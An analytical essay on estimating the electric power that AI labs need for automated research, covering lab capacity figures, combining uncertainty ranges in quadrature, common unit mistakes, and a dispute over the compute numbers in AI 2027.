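A lab needs more than half a gigawatt in total to use half a gigawatt for research, because it also serves customers. At OpenAI's R&D share of 64%, it would need about 780 MW. Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026 may have been as low as 27%, which would require 1.85 GW. Nesov estimates that serving the largest models takes "north of high hundreds of megawatts", so a company with half a gigawatt and a popular product may have little left for research.

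OpenAI and Anthropic could probably free half a gigawatt for a single effort, but only by taking power from other work. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both were looking for data centers of 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt sites were under construction. Half a gigawatt would require 17 to 25 of these smaller sites, which would suit agents and small experiments better than a large training run.

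OpenAI's larger capacity figures don't show that it has spare computers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the company has reached 10 GW of capacity in the United States, a target it had set for 2029. OpenAI contracted 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, far too recently for new sites of that size to be running. The 10 GW seems to be capacity that OpenAI has arranged to use, and much of it may not be built yet.

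SpaceXAI plans to add 660,000 GPUs in 2026, which would bring its total to nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). If the new chips were all GB300s, they would need 1.46 GW of IT power, enough for almost three half-gigawatt research efforts. But the company now also rents capacity to competitors, so its own researchers will not get all of it.

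According to Epoch AI, the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone used 10–15%. Those shares imply a world total of about 12 to 17 million H100e. Half a gigawatt of GB200s would be 3.5–5% of that total. A large cloud company or a rich government could therefore assemble a project of this size, although it might have to wait for existing rental contracts to end.

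### China and the newer labs

Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1 GW data center in China that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). The company runs several clusters of 10,000 chips each. Even ten would total only 100,000 chips, so the part now running may draw well under half a gigawatt.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents, or a sixth of what half a gigawatt of GB200s provides.

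In *The Rise of NeoLabs*, Kotite and Rosenberg count more than $40 billion raised since 2024 by a group of new labs led by well-known researchers. At Epoch AI's price, all that money would build about 1 GW, and each lab has only part of it. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that $3 billion would rent half a gigawatt of GB200s for four and a half months. But the lab has no large user base, so it could use nearly everything it rents for research.

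Some startups have announced far more power than they can pay for themselves. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that Luma AI, which makes tools for generating images and video, raised $900 million in 2025 and plans a 2 GW cluster. Two gigawatts would cost about $76 billion at Epoch AI's price, more than 80 times what Luma raised. The project depends on Luma's partner Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

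Thinking Machines has the clearest path to half a gigawatt among the newer labs, but it won't get there in 2026. FutureSearch estimates that its contract with Google's cloud service covers 50 to 200 MW, and the B300 order adds only about 11 MW. The company has agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from early 2027, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026).

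FutureSearch doubts that all of this will arrive on time, and its median forecast for Thinking Machines is 0.7 GW at the end of 2028. The largest labs will probably be much further ahead by then. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AMD chips for use from 2027, and OpenAI plans to open a 3.2 GW site in Georgia in 2028, according to *Anthropic OpenAI fight for compute*.

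## Putting error bars on a power estimate

Half a gigawatt could support anywhere from a few thousand research agents to more than a million, depending on how much power each is assumed to need. Estimating the power needed for a given number of agents is just as uncertain, so the estimate should come with a range. That range covers only inputs that nobody knows precisely, not mistakes about what a published number measures, and some of those mistakes are larger than the range.

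### Combining the ranges

Without a final training run, the power of an automated research effort is

IT power = agents × compute per agent × (1 + R) × watts per unit of compute,

where R is the ratio of experiment power to agent power. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that each of the four factors lies between some low and high value, and call the high value divided by the low value the factor's range. In this illustration, the number of agents has a range of 10, compute per agent 5, the experiment factor 1 + R 10, and the hardware 1.5. An R between 0.1 and 10 gives 1 + R a range of 10.

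Multiplying the four ranges gives 750, but the total would span that much only if all four factors could be at their low ends together or at their high ends together. Independent errors partly cancel, because an estimate with too many agents will often have too little compute for each. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and when quantities are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. The logarithms of the ranges therefore combine like the sides of a right triangle, which statisticians call adding in quadrature:

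log(total range) = √[(log 10)² + (log 5)² + (log 10)² + (log 1.5)²] = √(1 + 0.489 + 1 + 0.031) = 1.587.

The total range spans a factor of 10^1.587, or about 39. That is a factor of 6.2 on either side of the central estimate, so a central estimate of 400 MW has a 90% range of 64 MW to 2.5 GW.

The table shows how much each factor contributes, and what the total range would be if the analyst knew that factor exactly.

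| Factor | Range | Share of total variance | Total range if known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 10 | 40% | 17 |
| Compute per agent | 5 | 19% | 27 |
| Experiment factor (1 + R) | 10 | 40% | 17 |
| Watts per unit of compute | 1.5 | 1% | 38 |

Perfect knowledge of the hardware would reduce the range only from 39 to 38, so someone estimating an AI workforce's needs should spend almost no time on PUE or server overheads until the other three factors are much better known. Narrowing the experiment factor helps far more. If R is between 1 and 6, then 1 + R runs from 2 to 7, and the total range falls to 22.

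The rule is exact when every factor follows a lognormal distribution and approximate otherwise. It works well for Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's IT power at the end of 2025. The estimate's three inputs have ranges of 1.44, 1.33 and 1.04, which combine to 1.59, the same as the ratio between the ends of Epoch AI's interval. This range is much narrower than 39 because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, so the estimate didn't require guessing the number of agents.

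Ranges have to be stated in the same way and at the same confidence level before they are combined. An estimate that is "within a factor of three" has a range of nine, since it could be three times too high or three times too low. Epoch AI's IT power estimates for individual sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which is a range of about 2. At 90% confidence, the range would be about 2.4.

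Quadrature also applies only to factors that multiply. The analyst adds the power for a final training run to the rest, so its range can't go under the same square root. Analysts usually solve this by having a computer draw a random value for every input, calculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the totals is the range. This method also works when inputs are lopsided or depend on each other.

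### When the errors are not independent

A lab with a fixed budget can run many cheap agents or a few expensive ones. If the number of agents is higher than expected, compute per agent is then probably lower, and the total is less uncertain than quadrature suggests. The opposite can happen when an analyst has a very ambitious project in mind and sets both numbers too high. To allow for this, the sum under the square root needs another term,

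2 × correlation × log 10 × log 5.

With a correlation of −0.5 between the two, the total range in the illustration is 22 instead of 39. The range is 62 with a correlation of +0.5 and 95 with a perfect correlation.

Epoch AI's model of Anthropic's computing capacity uses reported cloud spending of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, each uncertain by about 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors. The correlation is sensible because both figures come from the same outlet's reporting and may share the same definition of spending. A shared error matters less for a growth rate because it partly cancels when one year's spending is divided by the other's. The high end of each spending estimate is 1.44 times the low end. For the growth between the two years, that ratio would be 1.67 if the errors were independent, but it is 1.44 with the correlation.

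Errors in a forecast tend to be correlated from year to year, which widens its range. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, after five years in which power grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The high growth rate is only 1.32 times the low one. If each year's error were independent of the others, the high estimate after five years would be 1.9 times the low one. But an error in the growth rate repeats every year, so the ratio is 1.32⁵, or about 4.

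### Mistakes about what a figure measures

Quadrature is meant for real uncertainty. Misreading a unit shifts the whole range up or down, and correcting that mistake is better than widening the range to cover it. The table lists five common mistakes.

| Mistake | Size of the error | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading IT power as facility power | Site's needs too low by a factor of 1.2–1.4 | Another source gives the same site 20–40% more power |
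| Reading rated capacity as average draw | Energy use too high by a factor of 1.25–1.7 | Annual energy equals capacity times 8,760 hours |
| Reading announced capacity as operating capacity | Often a factor of 2, sometimes 5 or more | Words such as "up to", "secured" or "plans", or a completion date years away |
| Using a chip's TDP for the whole server | IT power too low by a factor of 2.1 for the H100 and 1.7 for the GB200 | Power per chip matches the chip's data sheet |
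| Multiplying H100-equivalents by an H100's watts | IT power too high by a factor of up to 1.8 | About 1,450 W per H100e in a fleet with many newer chips |

IT power and facility power are easy to confuse in reports on OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure will support the site. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the full site 8 GW of IT power. The ratio of 1.25 is a plausible PUE, although some of the 10 GW might be spare capacity. If the site used GB200s, 8 GW would run 3.8 million of them. An analyst who mistook the 10 GW for IT power would estimate 4.8 million.

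Nvidia has guaranteed the financing for the first 4.25 GW in Ohio. Deutscher calls this data center capacity, and Lilly specifies that it is IT power. At the same ratio of 1.25, that is 5.3 GW of facility power.

Energy bills and emissions depend on average draw, while grid connections depend on peak capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Gartner estimates that AI-optimized servers used about 95 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025 and will use 175 in 2026. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 10.8 GW in 2025 and 20 GW in 2026. If these servers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, the 2026 figure implies 25 to 33 GW of capacity, not counting cooling.

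The 60–80% range is Epoch AI's estimate rather than a measurement. Operators seldom publish how much power their AI clusters draw, so the conversion between capacity and energy could be off by more than that range suggests. Chip utilization can't be used instead, because chips can draw most of their rated power even at 40% utilization.

Treating the chips' TDP as the whole server's power is a larger mistake, and it makes an estimate too low. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s needs about 251 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, but the chips' TDP adds up to only 120 MW. Using an H100's watts per H100e for newer chips makes an estimate too high. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 1,453 W each, they would need 2.5 GW, a third more than the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed, because its fleet included many Blackwell chips, which use less power per H100e.

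### OpenAI's many announcements of 10 gigawatts

The figure of 10 GW appears in at least three announcements about OpenAI, and none of them describes computers that were running at the time.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a letter of intent with Nvidia to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed the systems. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December that they still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal has seemingly vanished* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the deal had not closed by February and that Nvidia's chief executive said the $100 billion was "never a commitment".

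The Ohio project is firmer, because OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. But only 800 MW of computing capacity, a tenth of the planned IT power, is due in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of 10 GW of capacity in the United States, but much of that is probably contracted and not yet built.

Adding the three announcements gives 30 GW, which is almost certainly too high. The Ohio site will use Nvidia chips and have Nvidia's financial backing, so some gigawatts may be counted in more than one announcement. An analyst who read the letter of intent as operating capacity would have overestimated that capacity by a factor of five, since OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

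Delays also affect projects that are much closer to completion. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only about 50–60% of the US data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will come online on time. For a gigawatt due next year, 500 to 600 MW is therefore a better central estimate, unless there is specific evidence about the site. Such evidence can also lower the estimate, as when satellite images showed that Microsoft had paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

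Epoch AI's database is a good place to check whether a site is operating, but it covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A site missing from the database may still exist, particularly if it is small or outside the United States.

### The 70-gigawatt reading of AI 2027

One dispute over AI 2027 involved several of these mistakes. The newsletter writer Friedman took AI 2027 to mean that its leading company, OpenBrain, would run 100 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and draw 70 GW. A reader replied in the comments that OpenBrain would have about 14 million, and that AI 2027 put the company's power at 5.4 GW.

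The gap looks like the result of multiplying H100-equivalents by an H100's watts, but the numbers point to something else.

| Estimate for 2027 | H100e | Power (GW) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, for OpenBrain | 100 million | 70 | 700 |
| AI 2027, for the whole world | 100 million | 62 | 620 |
| AI 2027, for the leading company | 15 million | about 10 | about 670 |
| The reader's calculation, for OpenBrain | 14 million | 7.7 | 550 |

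The main mistake was counting the whole world's chips as one company's. The estimates differ by less than 30% in watts per H100e but by a factor of seven in the number of chips. In AI 2027's compute forecast, 100 million H100e is the world's total stock at the end of 2027, and the leading company has 15 million. At Friedman's 700 W each, 15 million H100e would need 10.5 GW, almost exactly the forecast's figure.

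Friedman's 700 W is also the H100's TDP. If the figure came from there, two mistakes nearly canceled, because using TDP makes an estimate too low and ignoring the better efficiency of newer chips makes it too high. AI 2027 assumed that an H100 needs 1,000 W of data center power. At that rate, 100 million H100e would have needed 100 GW.

The 5.4 GW in the reader's reply is also doubtful, and about 10 GW is the better figure to quote. AI 2027's summary for 2026 already gives OpenBrain, the leading company, 6 GW of peak power, and its text gives the company around 10 GW by December 2027. The reader calculated 7.7 GW by assuming that every chip would be an Nvidia Rubin, drawing 3,300 W and running six times as fast as an H100. The reader then guessed that 7.7 GW was the peak and 5.4 GW the average. That 70% ratio is realistic for a data center, but it doesn't explain why the company would need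 less power at the end of 2027 than in 2026.

In fairness to Friedman, these numbers are inconsistent in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027*. A footnote to the scenario states that "the project" has 100 million H100-equivalents, which is easy to read as OpenBrain's total. The scenario also puts the power of all AI worldwide at 38 GW in 2026, compared with 29 GW in the compute forecast.

Comparing Friedman's figure for one company with totals would have exposed the problem without any knowledge of chips. Goldman Sachs expects all data centers in the United States to need 66 GW in 2027, which is less than that figure. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so an estimate that gives all of it to a single lab should look suspicious.

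Early evidence suggests that AI 2027 was better at forecasting power than computing capacity. For late 2025, its scenario gave OpenBrain 2 GW and 2.5 million H100e. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of that year but only about 1.74 million H100e. AI 2027 overestimated how much computation each watt would support. If its estimate is still too high in 2027, 15 million H100e will need more than 10 GW.

### How estimates age

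An estimate in gigawatts can be right when it is made and badly wrong two years later. New chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so the same computation needs less power. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year. Together, these improvements cut the power needed for the same training result by a factor of about 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year.

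But developers keep training larger models, so the power required by the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year. The table shows how a starting requirement of 500 MW changes under each assumption.

| Years later | Same computation (MW) | Same training result (MW) | Keeping up with the largest runs (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 357 | 119 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 255 | 28 | 2,420 |

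After two years, the largest figure is more than 80 times the smallest. An old estimate may therefore need to go up or down, depending on whether it was for the power needed to reach a fixed capability or to keep pace with the leading labs.

A missing date also widens the range. Suppose an estimate could date from any time in a two-year period. If it describes a fixed amount of computation, the uncertain date adds a factor with a range of 1.4², or about 2, and the total range in the earlier illustration rises only from 39 to 41. If it describes a fixed training result, the added factor has a range of 4.2², or about 18, and the total range rises to 104. In that case, finding the estimate's date can narrow the total range more than improving any other input.

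The 40% a year applies to new chips, and a data center that keeps its old chips doesn't become more efficient. OpenAI's fleet, a mix of old and new chips, gained 28% in computing capacity per megawatt in 2024 and 43% in 2025. AI 2027 used an older estimate of 26% a year for new chips. Over five years, that rate would make new chips 3.2 times as efficient, compared with 5.4 times at 40%.

Plans for future sites need the same adjustment. If computation per watt grows 40% a year, chips in 2032 would do 7.5 times as much per watt as those of 2026. The 8 GW of IT power planned in Ohio could then do the work of 60 GW today if OpenAI filled the whole site with 2032 chips. It will install some chips years earlier, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the site can be upgraded with each new generation.

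### A checklist for published figures

- Find out whether the figure is IT power or facility power. If the source doesn't specify, calculate both, using a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.
- Check whether it is peak capacity or average draw. A figure in terawatt-hours a year gives an average.
- Look for the date when the computers start running, and count only the phases that are already open as operating capacity.
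- Identify whose computers the figure covers (one project, one company or the whole world) and whether it includes serving customers.
- Note when the estimate was made, which chips it assumes, and whether it is for a fixed result or for keeping up with the leading labs.
- Divide the IT power by the number of H100e. The largest current sites need about 800 to 1,300 W for each, so a result far outside that range suggests a mistake.
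- Compare the figure with a larger total, such as all the company's data centers or all those in the country.
- For an estimate built from several guesses, combine their ranges and work on the widest one first.
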